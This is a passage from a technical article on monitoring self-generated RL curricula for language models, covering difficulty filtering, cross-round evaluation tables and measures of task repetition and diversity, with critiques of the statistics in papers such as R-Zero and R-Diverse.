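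The usable-group share can stay high while the admission share falls sharply, because the filter removes unsuitable tasks before the solver trains on them. A monitor that logs only training groups would not show this drop. But a low admission share does not prove that a run is failing, since it fell below 1% in one run that remained stable.

Training software often records these results already, but methods that save computation can leave gaps. *SPEED-RL* (2025) first makes four to eight attempts at each task and completes the group of attempts only if the task looks suitable. A histogram of completed groups would therefore omit very low and very high pass rates. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, train a second model to predict pass rates, which identified suitable tasks 12 to 17 times faster than making the attempts. When a run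 uses such a predictor, the monitor should have the solver attempt a random sample of all proposals, including those the predictor rejected.

In a sample of 200 tasks, a share of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. A fall from 80% to 70% between two such samples is about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, so it is worth acting on. Detecting a fall of five points takes about 560 tasks per round.

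### How often the difficulty filter makes mistakes

A filter estimates a task's pass rate from only a few attempts, so it admits some unsuitable tasks and rejects some good ones. The table shows how often a task meets R-Zero's rule of three to seven matches in ten attempts, and how often it meets the equivalent rule for twenty attempts. The table assumes the filter compares each attempt with a fixed correct answer.

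| True pass rate | Kept with 3 to 7 successes in 10 | Kept with 6 to 14 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 7% | 1% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 32% | 20% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 62% | 58% |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 82% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 96% |

Some versions of R-Zero widen the band to include eight successes in ten, which raises the chance of keeping a task with a true pass rate of 0.9 from 7% to 26%.

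The effect of a 7% error rate depends on the mix of tasks the proposer writes. Suppose 80% of the proposals are hard tasks with a true pass rate of 0.1, and the other 20% are medium tasks with a true pass rate of 0.5. The filter keeps 7% of the hard tasks and 89% of the medium ones, so hard tasks make up 24% of the pool. These hard tasks have an average pass rate of 0.32 on the attempts used to admit them. On fresh attempts the rate returns to 0.1, and all five attempts in a group fail 59% of the time.

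The filter's own attempts therefore make the pool look more suitable than it is. Calculating the pass rates of admitted tasks from new attempts corrects this. The first solver updates of each round already provide these attempts, so no extra sampling is needed.

Pass rates also go out of date as the solver changes. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tracked 1,495 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on that collection. The model attempted each problem 32 times at every checkpoint. Of the 270 problems that began with a pass rate between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were in that range at the end, and 104 others had entered it. Chance explains part of this turnover, but a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 would fall outside the range in only 11% of measurements. The problems' order of difficulty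 changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and end.

Measuring pass rates again before counting old tasks as suitable matters most for systems such as Absolute Zero, whose pool keeps tasks from earlier in training. DRIFT instead keeps a moving average of each task's pass rate, which reduces noise but lags when the solver improves quickly.

### What an agreement rate of 0.5 can hide

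In a run with majority voting, the measured pass rate is an agreement rate, which behaves differently from a success rate. If the solver gives one of two answers with equal probability, the more frequent answer in ten attempts will have an average share of 0.62, and its share can never be below 0.5. Agreement rates from small samples are too high because they always count whichever answer happened to come up more often.

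The more serious problem is that the majority can be wrong, as the earlier price example showed. A question with a wrong pseudo-label falls in the same histogram bar as a correctly labelled one with the same agreement rate, and it can also count towards the usable-group share.

The accuracy of the pseudo-labels limits how far the agreement rate can be from the solver's true accuracy. In the third round of R-Zero, Huang and colleagues found that 63% of the pseudo-labels matched the answers of GPT-4o, which served as the reference judge. If that figure held for questions with an agreement rate of 0.5, the solver's average accuracy on them would be between 31.5% and 50%. The lower figure applies if the solver never finds the right answer when its majority answer is wrong.

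A run of this kind needs a second histogram, showing how often the solver's answers to each question match the reference judge's. A few hundred questions per round are enough. If the agreement histogram stays centred while the reference histogram shifts towards zero, the proposer is finding questions on which the solver's answers disagree with each other and are mostly wrong.

### Which pass rates train best

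The usual argument for aiming at one half comes from Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, which Huang and colleagues cite in support of R-Zero's reward. It concerns a solver that maximises its reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its starting policy. For a task with pass rate p, the distance between the starting policy and the best one under this rule is

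D = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

When β is large, p(1 − p)/(2β²) is a good approximation of D, and it is largest at p = 1/2. But R-Zero uses a β of 0.01, and D is then largest at a pass rate of about 0.01. Bae and colleagues state that D is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), but at p = 1/2 and β = 1, for example, D is 0.120 and the formula gives 0.125.

That does not make nearly impossible tasks the best ones to train on. D measures the distance to the best policy, and a solver that almost never succeeds has little chance of reaching that policy from a handful of attempts. Still, it does mean the case for medium difficulty has to rest on the mixture of results within each group and on experiments.

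Bae and colleagues also ran the most direct experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with known answers and had it attempt each problem 16 times. They discarded problems whose pass rate fell outside a chosen band and drew replacements until each batch had 16 problems.

| Problems kept for training | Average over five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
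| All except unanimous groups | 27.3 |
| Pass rate between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |
| All except unanimous failures | 24.9 |
| All except unanimous successes | 24.2 |

The scores for the three narrowest bands are too close to rank, because a single problem on AIME, one of the five benchmarks, moves the average by 0.67 points. The gain of almost four points over no filtering is more convincing. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 39.6 to 41.8, with the band from 0.3 to 0.7.

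The last two rows are odd because unanimous successes provide no signal about correctness, so replacing them with other problems should not lower the score by two points. Bae and colleagues argue that training needs a balance of easy and hard problems. The difference could also be variation between runs, since the paper gives only one score per setting.

Narrow pass-rate bands also take longer to fill. Training filtered to pass rates from 0.4 to 0.6 beat the best result of unfiltered training in fewer than half as many updates, but each update needed many more attempts.

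Other experiments support choosing tasks with pass rates near the middle of the range. Gao and colleagues found that tasks with a pass rate of about 0.5 gave the most improvement per sample. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), a target of 0.5 worked better than 0.3 or 0.7 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The other two targets filled the batches with tasks that the model always or never solved. *ExGRPO* (2025) reports better results from sampling centred on 0.5 than from skewed sampling.

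*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training only on problems the models failed to solve hurt more than training only on medium-difficulty problems helped. Compared with training on the full set, the medium-difficulty problems raised three models' averages by 0.45 to 0.96 points, while the unsolved problems lowered them by 1.07, 5.75 and 11.24 points.

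Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They ranked training problems by the model's pass rate before training, then compared runs that each used a tenth of the problems. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the hardest tenth raised accuracy by 34.2 points, a random tenth by 29.5, a middle tenth by 26.7 and the easiest by 3.5.

The usable-group share largely resolves the conflict. Over all of training, 34.1% of groups from the hardest tenth of problems were mixed, compared with 24.5% from the middle and 3.7% from the easiest. Most of the pool was easy for this model, so the hardest problems were the ones that stayed solvable without becoming trivial. Across models and subsets, the usable-group share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement (R² = 0.66).

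The gains are not proportional to the share, though. When Pikus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, the share ranged from 20.9% to 55.2%, but the gains only ranged from 36.5 to 40.3 points. They also claim that hard problems alone improve performance on AIME 2025, but the rise from 33.3% to 40.0% is only one more correct answer out of 15 questions.

Li, Chen and Lu tested whether a solver should move to harder tasks as it improves. Their staged curriculum began with tasks that had pass rates of 0.625 to 0.875, then moved down through overlapping bands. The table gives GSM8K test accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

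| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No difficulty selection | 64.4% |
| Fixed band, 0.375 to 0.625 | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to the band from 0.25 to 0.5 | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 further updates at 0.125 to 0.375 | 64.1% |

All three runs improved through the 0.25–0.5 band and declined in the harder band. The comparison also favours the fixed band, because Li, Chen and Lu used its best test score but chose the staged checkpoint without looking at the test set. However, the staged solver had trained on easier tasks first, so the result does not isolate the effect of the 0.25–0.5 band. The fixed band brought almost no gain over ordinary training, unlike in Bae and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that Bae and colleagues replaced the rejected problems, whereas Li, Chen and Lu left them out of the update.

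Two further results give reason to expect less from a difficulty target. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent benefit from ordering deductive reasoning tasks by difficulty. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trained a model to choose tasks according to how much they improved the solver. This method beat its strongest competitor by 3.25 points on Countdown and 8.5 points on a set of abstract puzzles. The competing methods included one that selected tasks with a predicted pass rate near 50%.

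A higher usable-group share is not always better. Larger groups raise the share automatically, but *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that going from four attempts per problem to sixteen improved pass@256 when the training problems were hard and reduced it when they were easy. Extra attempts at easy problems mostly reinforced solutions that the model already had.

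The evidence supports excluding tasks that the solver always or never solves, and keeping those with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 or 0.3 to 0.7 is a reasonable default. It does not support treating a drift from 0.5 to 0.4 as a fault. But these experiments mostly used existing tasks with reliable answers. In a self-generated curriculum with majority voting, harder questions have less accurate labels, so the case for avoiding tasks with low pass rates is stronger.

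### The cross-evaluation table

The pass rate in each round depends on both the solver and the tasks, and both can change between rounds. A steady rate of 0.5 could therefore mean that the solver is improving as the tasks get harder, or that neither is changing. Bae and colleagues distinguished these cases by testing different checkpoints on the same training batches. Pass rates stayed near 0.5 for the model in training, but the checkpoint from before training had lower pass rates on later batches than on earlier ones.

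A cross-evaluation table extends this comparison to every round. It requires saving the solver and a random sample of tasks at the end of each round, obtaining reference answers, and testing every saved solver on every sample. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for a variant of R-Zero that also penalises similarity to questions from earlier rounds, using 200 questions from each of five rounds and GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The table takes 6,000 attempts if each solver answers each question once.

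| Questions from | Untrained solver | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | **47.5** | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Round 2 | 44.0 | **50.5** | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Round 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | **49.5** | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Round 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | **48.0** | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Round 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 | **47.0** | 50.5 |

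Each column shows one solver's pass rates on successive question sets, so changes down a column reflect changes in the questions. Solver 1's pass rate falls from 55.0% on the first set to 41.0% on the fifth, which suggests that the questions became harder. If the curriculum had stalled, the pass rate would have stayed flat.

Each row shows how the solver's accuracy on a fixed set of questions changes over training. On the first set, accuracy rises from 47.5% to 60.5%. If accuracy fell from left to right, the solver would be forgetting how to solve earlier tasks. R-Diverse guards against this by including old questions in later training.

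The bold diagonal shows the pass rate on each question set for the solver that the proposer was targeting when it wrote the set. These values run from 47.0% to 50.5%, so the average difficulty kept pace with the solver. The cell to the right of each bold value shows the pass rate on the same questions after the solver had trained on that round's data. The five gains are 7.5, 3.5, 2.0, 3.5 and 3.5 points. If these gains shrank to zero, the solver would no longer be learning even the kind of task it was training on.

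Each cell has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Cells in the same column use different questions, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 5 points. Solver 1's fall of 14 points is nearly three times that, but no single change between successive rounds is large enough to distinguish from noise. The untrained solver's fall of 8.5 points is also inconclusive. Cells in the same row share their questions, so if one result in five changes between two solvers, the standard error of the difference is only about 3 points. The 13-point rise on the first set is more than four times that.

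*R-Diverse* presents the diagonal as evidence that the proposer still targets the point of greatest uncertainty, but only a histogram of per-question pass rates for each bold cell could establish that. The five diagonal values each have an error of 3.5 points, which could conceal a drift of several points. They are also averages, so a set on which the solver always succeeds at half the questions and always fails the rest would produce the same 50%.

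### When wrong reference answers look like harder questions

The columns are only as reliable as the reference answers. If GPT-4o answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly and the solver never repeats GPT-4o's mistakes, the measured pass rate is *a* times the solver's true accuracy. If Solver 1's true accuracy stayed at 55%, a drop in the accuracy of the reference answers from 100% to about 75% would produce the whole fall to 41%. Questions with no valid answer also lower the measured pass rate, because the judge will usually supply an answer anyway.

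Errors of this kind lower every solver's score by roughly the same proportion. In R-Diverse's table, each solver's score on the fifth set is between 69% and 83% of its score on the first. Given the sampling error, such errors could have reduced every score to about three quarters of its first value, but a real increase in difficulty could produce the same pattern. One check is to have a second strong judge answer about 100 questions from the first set and 100 from the last. If the judges agree much less often on the last set, the rise in difficulty is uncertain.

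R-Zero shows that a table like this can look healthy shortly before a run declines. Huang and colleagues built a smaller table for the first three rounds, also using 200 questions per set and GPT-4o's answers. The first-round solver's score fell from 59.0% on the first set to 47.0% on the third, while the solvers that the three sets targeted scored 48.0%, 53.0% and 45.0%. These figures resemble R-Diverse's, but the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63% over the same rounds. When Li, He and colleagues ran both methods for five rounds, R-Zero's mathematics average fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, while R-Diverse's rose to 52.6.

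In the smaller table, R-Zero's second-round solver scored 1.5 to 2 points below the first-round solver on all three sets, including the questions from its own round. With 200 questions, differences of that size are within the sampling error, so they aren't clear evidence that the solver got worse. Detecting a two-point drop would take about 2,000 questions per set, assuming the two solvers get different results on one question in five.

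## Measuring repetition and diversity among the generated tasks

A repeated task can still have an ideal pass rate, so a monitor also has to compare the tasks with one another. It can compare their wording, meaning, or the steps needed to solve them, with the computation required increasing roughly in that order.

Two word problems show how the methods differ:

- A farm keeps chickens and rabbits. Together they have 35 heads and 94 legs. How many rabbits are there?
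- Motorcycles and cars fill 35 spaces in a garage. Someone counts 94 wheels in total. Find the number of cars.

Both lead to the equations x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, and the answer to both is 12.

### Shared wording

The measures that take the least compute use n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of tasks by the total number of n-grams. The two problems above contain 37 two-word sequences and none occurs twice, so their distinct-2 is 1, the highest possible value. A low distinct-n indicates that the proposer repeats phrases. But the score also falls as a sample grows, because phrases such as "how many" recur. The samples from each round should therefore contain the same number of words.

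BLEU, which R-Zero uses for its repetition penalty, compares two texts:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-grams in the first text that also occur in the second, and b lowers the score if the first text is shorter. The two word problems have no two-word sequence in common, so their BLEU is zero. Self-BLEU scores each task in a set against all the others and averages the results. A high value means the tasks share much of their wording. Self-BLEU rises with sample size, because each task has more chances of a match. In at least one test, n-gram measures also failed to reveal a problem.

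A monitor can reuse R-Zero's BLEU clusters at no extra cost. The average repetition penalty over a batch is

Σ (|C|/B)²

where the sum runs over all clusters, |C| is the size of a cluster and B is the size of the batch. This is the chance that two random draws from the batch land in the same cluster, and its reciprocal is the effective number of clusters. If all 128 questions in a batch differ, the effective number is 128. If 32 of them form one cluster and the rest differ, it drops to about 15.

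### Similar meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Embeddings can match paraphrases that share few words, but they also reflect a story's subject, so the chicken problem may score as more similar to an unrelated farm problem than to the garage problem.

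The average similarity over all pairs of questions in a round is a poor detector of duplicates. Suppose a round of 100 questions consists of 50 unrelated questions, each appearing twice. The average similarity is only 0.01, because 98 of each question's 99 comparisons are with unrelated questions. A monitor should also record the similarity between each question and its nearest neighbour, which is 1 for every question in this example.

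Some papers also report the spread, which is the average distance between the questions and their common centre. If every vector has length one, the average squared distance to the centre of n questions is

(1 − average similarity) × (n − 1)/n

The spread falls almost automatically when the average similarity rises, so reporting both measures provides little more evidence than reporting one.

The Vendi score estimates how many different questions a sample effectively contains. The calculation starts with a table K of the similarities between all n questions, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is

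exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all n questions are identical and n if they are all unrelated. Two questions with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75, and two with a similarity of 0.9 score 1.22. The 50 identical pairs score 50 out of a possible 100, so the Vendi score can be used to detect duplication that isn't apparent from the average similarity.

The Vendi Score is hard to interpret on its own, because embedding models often give any two mathematics questions a fairly high similarity. If every pair in a set of 200 different questions had a similarity of 0.6, the score would be only 16. Scoring 200 human-written problems with the same embedding model gives a useful baseline.

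### Coverage of a fixed set of problem types

A drop in the Vendi score does not show which kinds of problem the proposer has stopped writing. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) tracks this with a method called Prism. Before training begins, Prism embeds about 12,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and groups them into 128 clusters. It then assigns each generated question to the cluster with the nearest centre. The clusters never change, so the number of questions in each can be compared across rounds.

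The table shows how the questions from three proposers were distributed across 128 clusters. The effective number of clusters comes from the entropy of the counts and would be 128 if every cluster held the same number of questions.

| Proposer | Clusters with at least one question | Effective number of clusters | Share of questions in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 31 | 61.2% |
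| R-Zero | 65 | 13 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 56 | 42.4% |

One cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, nearly 50 times the average cluster size and well over a third of the total. Almost all were versions of one problem, finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

Prism uses the same clusters in the proposer's reward. The reward for difficulty peaks when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and Prism multiplies it by

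1 + 5 × exp(−visits to the cluster / average visits per cluster)

A question from an unvisited cluster earns six times the difficulty reward, while one from a cluster with five times the average number of visits earns almost no bonus. Visit counts carry over between rounds, but older visits gradually count less.

Prism's coverage is weak evidence of real variety because training rewarded coverage in the same embedding space that Mishra used to measure it. Mishra acknowledges this and suggests checking with a different embedding model. R-Zero's reward did not use these clusters, so its drop from 89 clusters to 65 is a more trustworthy finding.

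It is less clear that wider coverage improved the solver. Prism averaged 52.5 over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 49.9 for R-Zero. Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as a new implementation, but at least five of its seven scores match the R-Zero scores in another paper to the second decimal place, so the two methods may not have run under the same conditions. On MATH-500, R-Zero scored 79.6, adding only the coverage reward gave 80.5, and also starting each new proposer from the latest solver gave 81.0. Both gains over R-Zero are smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is 1.8 points. With a weaker coverage bonus (a multiplier of 1 instead of 5), the score was 78.3, lower than R-Zero with no bonus.

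Embedding and sorting the questions took only 2.4 minutes in a round of almost two and a half hours. But a fixed map cannot show repetition within a cluster, and it assigns problem types missing from MATH to the nearest cluster. The number of occupied clusters also depends on the sample size. A proposer that covered all 128 clusters evenly would still leave about 27 of them empty in a sample of 200 questions, so comparing rounds requires large samples of equal size.

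### Program structure and answers

When the tasks are programs, a monitor can compare their structure. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues convert each proposed program into a syntax tree, which records how its statements and expressions fit together. They count the edits needed to turn that tree into the tree of another program, and average this count over a set of reference programs. For example, changing x + 1 to x * 2 takes two edits, one for the operator and one for the number.

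Another measure is answer diversity, which is 1 − p for each task, where p is the share of past answers identical to the task's answer. If 40% of past answers were "True", another task with the answer "True" scores 0.6. A low average suggests that the solver can earn reward by guessing common answers.

Both measures rose during training, although neither was part of the reward. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer learned to write more varied tasks. But the programs also became more complex during training. If they became longer too, their trees had more parts to edit, so the distance could rise even if the tasks were no more varied. Dividing the distance by the size of the larger tree removes much of this effect.

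Syntax trees can also make equivalent tasks look different. For example, a program that adds up a list with a loop does the same thing as one that uses Python's built-in sum function, but their trees are many edits apart. Answer diversity can similarly overstate variety, because a proposer can produce a new answer each time by changing a constant.

Another experiment gives indirect evidence that variety matters. Without six earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt, the solver's mathematics average fell from 38.4 to 33.1 and its coding average from 55.2 to 54.4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier tasks helped by increasing diversity, but they do not report diversity measures for this comparison.

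### The two errors in R-Zero's penalty

Li and colleagues argue in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's repetition penalty creates an illusion of diversity through two errors. First, it compares questions only within the current batch, so a proposer can return to problems from an earlier round without losing reward, as long as it does not write too many of them at once. Second, it uses BLEU, which compares wording instead of the skill a question requires. BLEU would treat the chicken and garage problems as unrelated even if they appeared in the same batch.

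Their examples of the second error fit the first better. They give three versions of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent, and describe the BLEU scores between them as relatively low. But the first two versions share a run of 14 words, and their BLEU is about 0.69 by the standard formula. A wording measure could easily have caught these two if they had been in the same batch, but the questions came from different rounds, so R-Zero never compared them.

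A better example of the second error is a pair of questions about painting a row of houses so that adjacent houses have different colours. One has 10 houses and 3 colours, and the other has 20 houses and 10 colours. Their stories also differ.

R-Diverse corrects the first error by keeping a memory of the questions that passed the difficulty filter in earlier rounds. It corrects the second by comparing solution procedures:

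1. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes a Python function that solves the question.
2. The function takes the numbers in the question as inputs and uses only neutral names such as n1, x and y. It has no comments, so nothing of the story should remain.
3. A second model, trained on code, converts the function into an embedding.
4. The cosine between two embeddings measures how similar the questions are.

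For the chicken problem, the function takes n1 = 35 and n2 = 94, solves x + y = n1 and 2x + 4y = n2, and returns y. The garage problem should produce the same function, so the similarity between the two problems would be 1 or close to it.

The measure may overstate repetition, because the same kind of code can solve problems that need different ideas. A coding model might answer many "find the smallest n" questions with a loop that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, even though a solver without a computer would need a different argument for each. The measure also doesn't test whether a question is valid, because the coding model is instructed to guess the intended meaning of a flawed question. It works only for tasks that a program can express, a limit that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

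The memory penalty uses two similarities for each new question, the highest with any earlier question and the average over all of them:

penalty = 0.5 × (highest − 0.5) + 0.5 × (average − 0.25)

If either bracket is negative, it counts as zero. A new question with a highest similarity of 0.8 and an average of 0.3 loses 0.175, which is 35% of the maximum difficulty reward of 0.5 in this version. R-Diverse also applies a penalty within each batch, based on the code embeddings, and draws 30% of the solver's training questions from earlier rounds.

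### Repetition in R-Zero and R-Diverse

Li and colleagues tracked five measures over five rounds of each method. R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell over those rounds, so anyone watching only the penalty would have concluded that the questions were becoming more varied.

| Measure | Calculation | R-Zero | R-Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition across rounds | Mean of each question's highest and average similarity to earlier questions | Rose | Lower than R-Zero |
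| Share judged to be duplicates | GPT-4o compares each question with its three nearest earlier questions | 71% to 84% | 59% to 53% |
| Repetition within a round | Average similarity over all pairs | Rose | Lower than R-Zero |
| Spread | Average distance from the centre of the round's questions | Lower than R-Diverse | Higher than R-Zero |
| Proposer entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token, over 200 outputs | Stayed low | 0.64 to 0.94 |

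The five results are not independent. Three of the measures use the code embeddings that R-Diverse's reward penalised, so an improvement in them shows mainly that the training worked as designed. Spread and repetition within a round also measure nearly the same thing. Proposer entropy does not use the embeddings, but a proposer can raise it by varying its wording.

The GPT-4o judge is the best check because it reads the questions themselves, but it still depends partly on the code embeddings, which determine the three earlier questions it receives. If R-Diverse's proposer learned to rewrite old problems in a way that produces unusual code, the search could miss the true duplicates and never pass them to the judge. Finding the nearest questions with an unrelated embedding model would remove this dependence.

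The judge also uses a broad definition of "duplicate". Under its instructions, two questions are duplicates if they use the same technique or test the same concept, and doubtful cases count as duplicates too. Two quite different problems that both need the quadratic formula would therefore qualify. The percentages are useful for comparing methods and rounds, but they do not mean that 84% of R-Zero's questions were copies.

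Part of the increase in R-Zero's share of duplicates may come from the growing memory of earlier questions. Suppose a proposer always draws evenly from 5,000 problem types. A new question has a 33% chance of repeating an earlier type when there are 2,000 earlier questions to compare against, and an 80% chance when there are 8,000. Comparing every round with the same number of earlier questions avoids this problem. R-Diverse's share of duplicates fell even though its memory also grew, so memory growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the methods.

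On 200 questions, a rise in the duplicate rate from 71% to 84% is about three times its standard error, so a monitor can detect a change this large with a modest sample. But the results don't establish a threshold for stopping, because the judge already counted 71% of R-Zero's questions as duplicates at the first measurement, and the solver's benchmark scores kept improving until the third round.

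### Did less repetition produce a better solver?

The next table compares benchmark results. The overall average gives equal weight to the mathematics average and each of three general reasoning benchmarks. SPIRAL trains models by having them play games against themselves, and Socratic-Zero gets its questions from an outside model.

| Method | 4B, mathematics | 4B, overall | 8B, mathematics | 8B, overall |
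|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.58 | 27.10 | 49.18 | 34.49 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.42 | 33.61 | 52.68 | 38.97 |
| SPIRAL | 47.00 | 34.22 | – | – |
| Socratic-Zero | – | – | 56.10 | 39.15 |
| R-Zero | 49.07 | 34.64 | 54.69 | 38.73 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.68 | 36.30 | 55.40 | 40.34 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.59 | 36.68 | 56.46 | 40.75 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse led R-Zero in mathematics by 1.6 points with the 4B model and by 0.7 with the 8B model. The gap grew later because R-Zero also declined with the 8B model, where its mathematics average was down to 53.1 by the fifth round. R-Diverse's average was at its highest in that round at both sizes.

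Li and colleagues describe R-Diverse's improvement as steady, but with the 4B model this is true only if AIME 2025 is included. Scores on that small benchmark were 11.7, 2.2, 6.3, 16.0 and 11.0 over the five rounds. The average of the other six benchmarks rose from 55.2 to 58.1 in the second round, stayed about level at 58.1 and 57.6 for the next two, and rose to 59.5 in the last. With the 8B model, the average of those six rose in every round, from 60.9 to 63.8. There is good evidence at both sizes that R-Diverse avoided R-Zero's decline, but the evidence for steady growth comes mainly from the 8B model.

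Li and colleagues also removed parts of R-Diverse one at a time, using the 4B model.

| Version | Mathematics average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.59 | – |
| No memory of earlier rounds | 49.62 | −2.97 |
| No penalty for similarity to earlier questions | 49.88 | −2.71 |
| No penalty for the highest similarity | 50.60 | −1.99 |
| No penalty for the average similarity | 50.64 | −1.95 |
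| No old questions in solver training | 51.18 | −1.41 |
| No skill-based comparison | 50.50 | −2.09 |
| No conversion of questions to code | 50.79 | −1.80 |
| No embedding-based similarity | 51.05 | −1.54 |

Every removal lowered the score, which supports correcting both errors. The order of importance is much less certain, because each version has only one score, and a ten-point swing on AIME 2025 changes the average by 1.4 points. Removing the memory caused the largest losses, so anyone making only one improvement over R-Zero's penalty should probably compare new questions with those of earlier rounds.

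The extra measurement need not slow training. One R-Diverse round took about 6 hours with the 4B model on eight GPUs, compared with 7.5 hours for R-Zero. Most of the speedup came from other software changes, but comparing embeddings was also slightly faster than computing BLEU for every pair of questions.

### Counting kinds of task

A simpler way to measure diversity in content rather than wording is to sort a sample of tasks into named categories and check how evenly the tasks are spread across them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for automated research agents in *Beneath the Diff*, sorting code edits rather than tasks. In their experiments, a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains another model, and the system keeps each edit that improves a test score. They sorted the edits into nine categories by what each was meant to change, such as the optimiser.

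For surface diversity, they compared the text of the 20 most recent accepted edits, pair by pair, and measured how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other. In a task on training a model to follow instructions, this measure stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, so the agent was still changing different lines of code. However, its edits increasingly served the same few purposes. Between the 30th and 300th attempts, the entropy of the categories fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats, equivalent to going from about 5.8 equally common categories to 3.3.

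Over much of the same period, the agent's score improved more on its own tests than on separate tests, and the gap grew from about 0.05 at the 60th attempt to 0.17 at the 300th. Raising the model's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, which makes its output more random, barely increased diversity. Averaged over four tasks, category entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.24 nats.

In this setting, unlike in a self-generated curriculum, the agent proposes changes to a training program instead of tasks, its parameters stay fixed, and running the program determines the score. An agent may also narrow its search for a good reason, if a few kinds of edit work best. The experiment shows that a text-based measure can stay flat while the underlying variety shrinks, but not how quickly that would happen in a curriculum or how much harm it would do.

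The counting method transfers easily to a mathematics curriculum. Someone can write a list of problem types before training, then have a model assign a few hundred questions to them each round and calculate the entropy. He and colleagues took their categories from the logs of other systems, so their own results could not influence the list. They had a second model label 200 edits, and its labels agreed closely with their automatic ones (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). With nine categories, a sample of 20 questions can underestimate entropy by about 0.2 nats, compared with about 0.02 for a sample of 200. A list written in advance can still miss a new kind of repetition, which a detector trained on past tasks may find.

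## Estimating how much new information each round adds

A detector trained on past tasks learns what was typical of earlier data and reacts to whatever differs, so it needs no list of problem types. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose such a detector in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Their measure, the learnable information gain defined earlier, covers both the questions and the solver's answers and gives one number per round.

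### How to compute the gain

1. Take the question-answer pairs from the last round's solver training, and join each question and answer into one text.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, on those texts for one pass.
3. Score every text from both rounds by the fitted model's average loss per token, −(1/T) Σ log P(token | preceding text), where T is the number of tokens.
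4. Average the scores within each round and subtract the last round's average from this round's.

If the average loss is 0.90 nats per token on the last round's texts and 1.05 on this round's, the gain is 0.15 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms).

The small model only has to recognise what is typical of a round and does not need to solve the tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that a much larger model would predict almost any mathematical text well and so miss real changes, while a much smaller one would give noisy scores. When Pythia was replaced with OPT-125M, which is from a different model family, the alarm went off in the same round. The procedure does not involve the solver, so it also works on the logs of a finished run.

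The gain has a standard error of about

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the text scores in each round and n is the number of texts. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 1,000 texts per round, the error is 0.013. Reducing it to 0.005 takes about 7,200 texts per round, and more if many of them answer the same question.

The small model has already trained on the last round's texts but not on this round's, so it will predict the old texts slightly better even if the proposer has changed nothing. This biases the gain upward, keeping it above zero and delaying the alarm. Holding out a tenth of the last round from fine-tuning, and using only that tenth as the baseline, removes the bias.

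### What the gain adds together

If the small model fits the last round exactly, the gain is the sum of two standard quantities. Let P_old be the distribution of texts in the last round and P_new the distribution in this one. For any text x,

−log P_old(x) = −log P_new(x) + log(P_new(x)/P_old(x))

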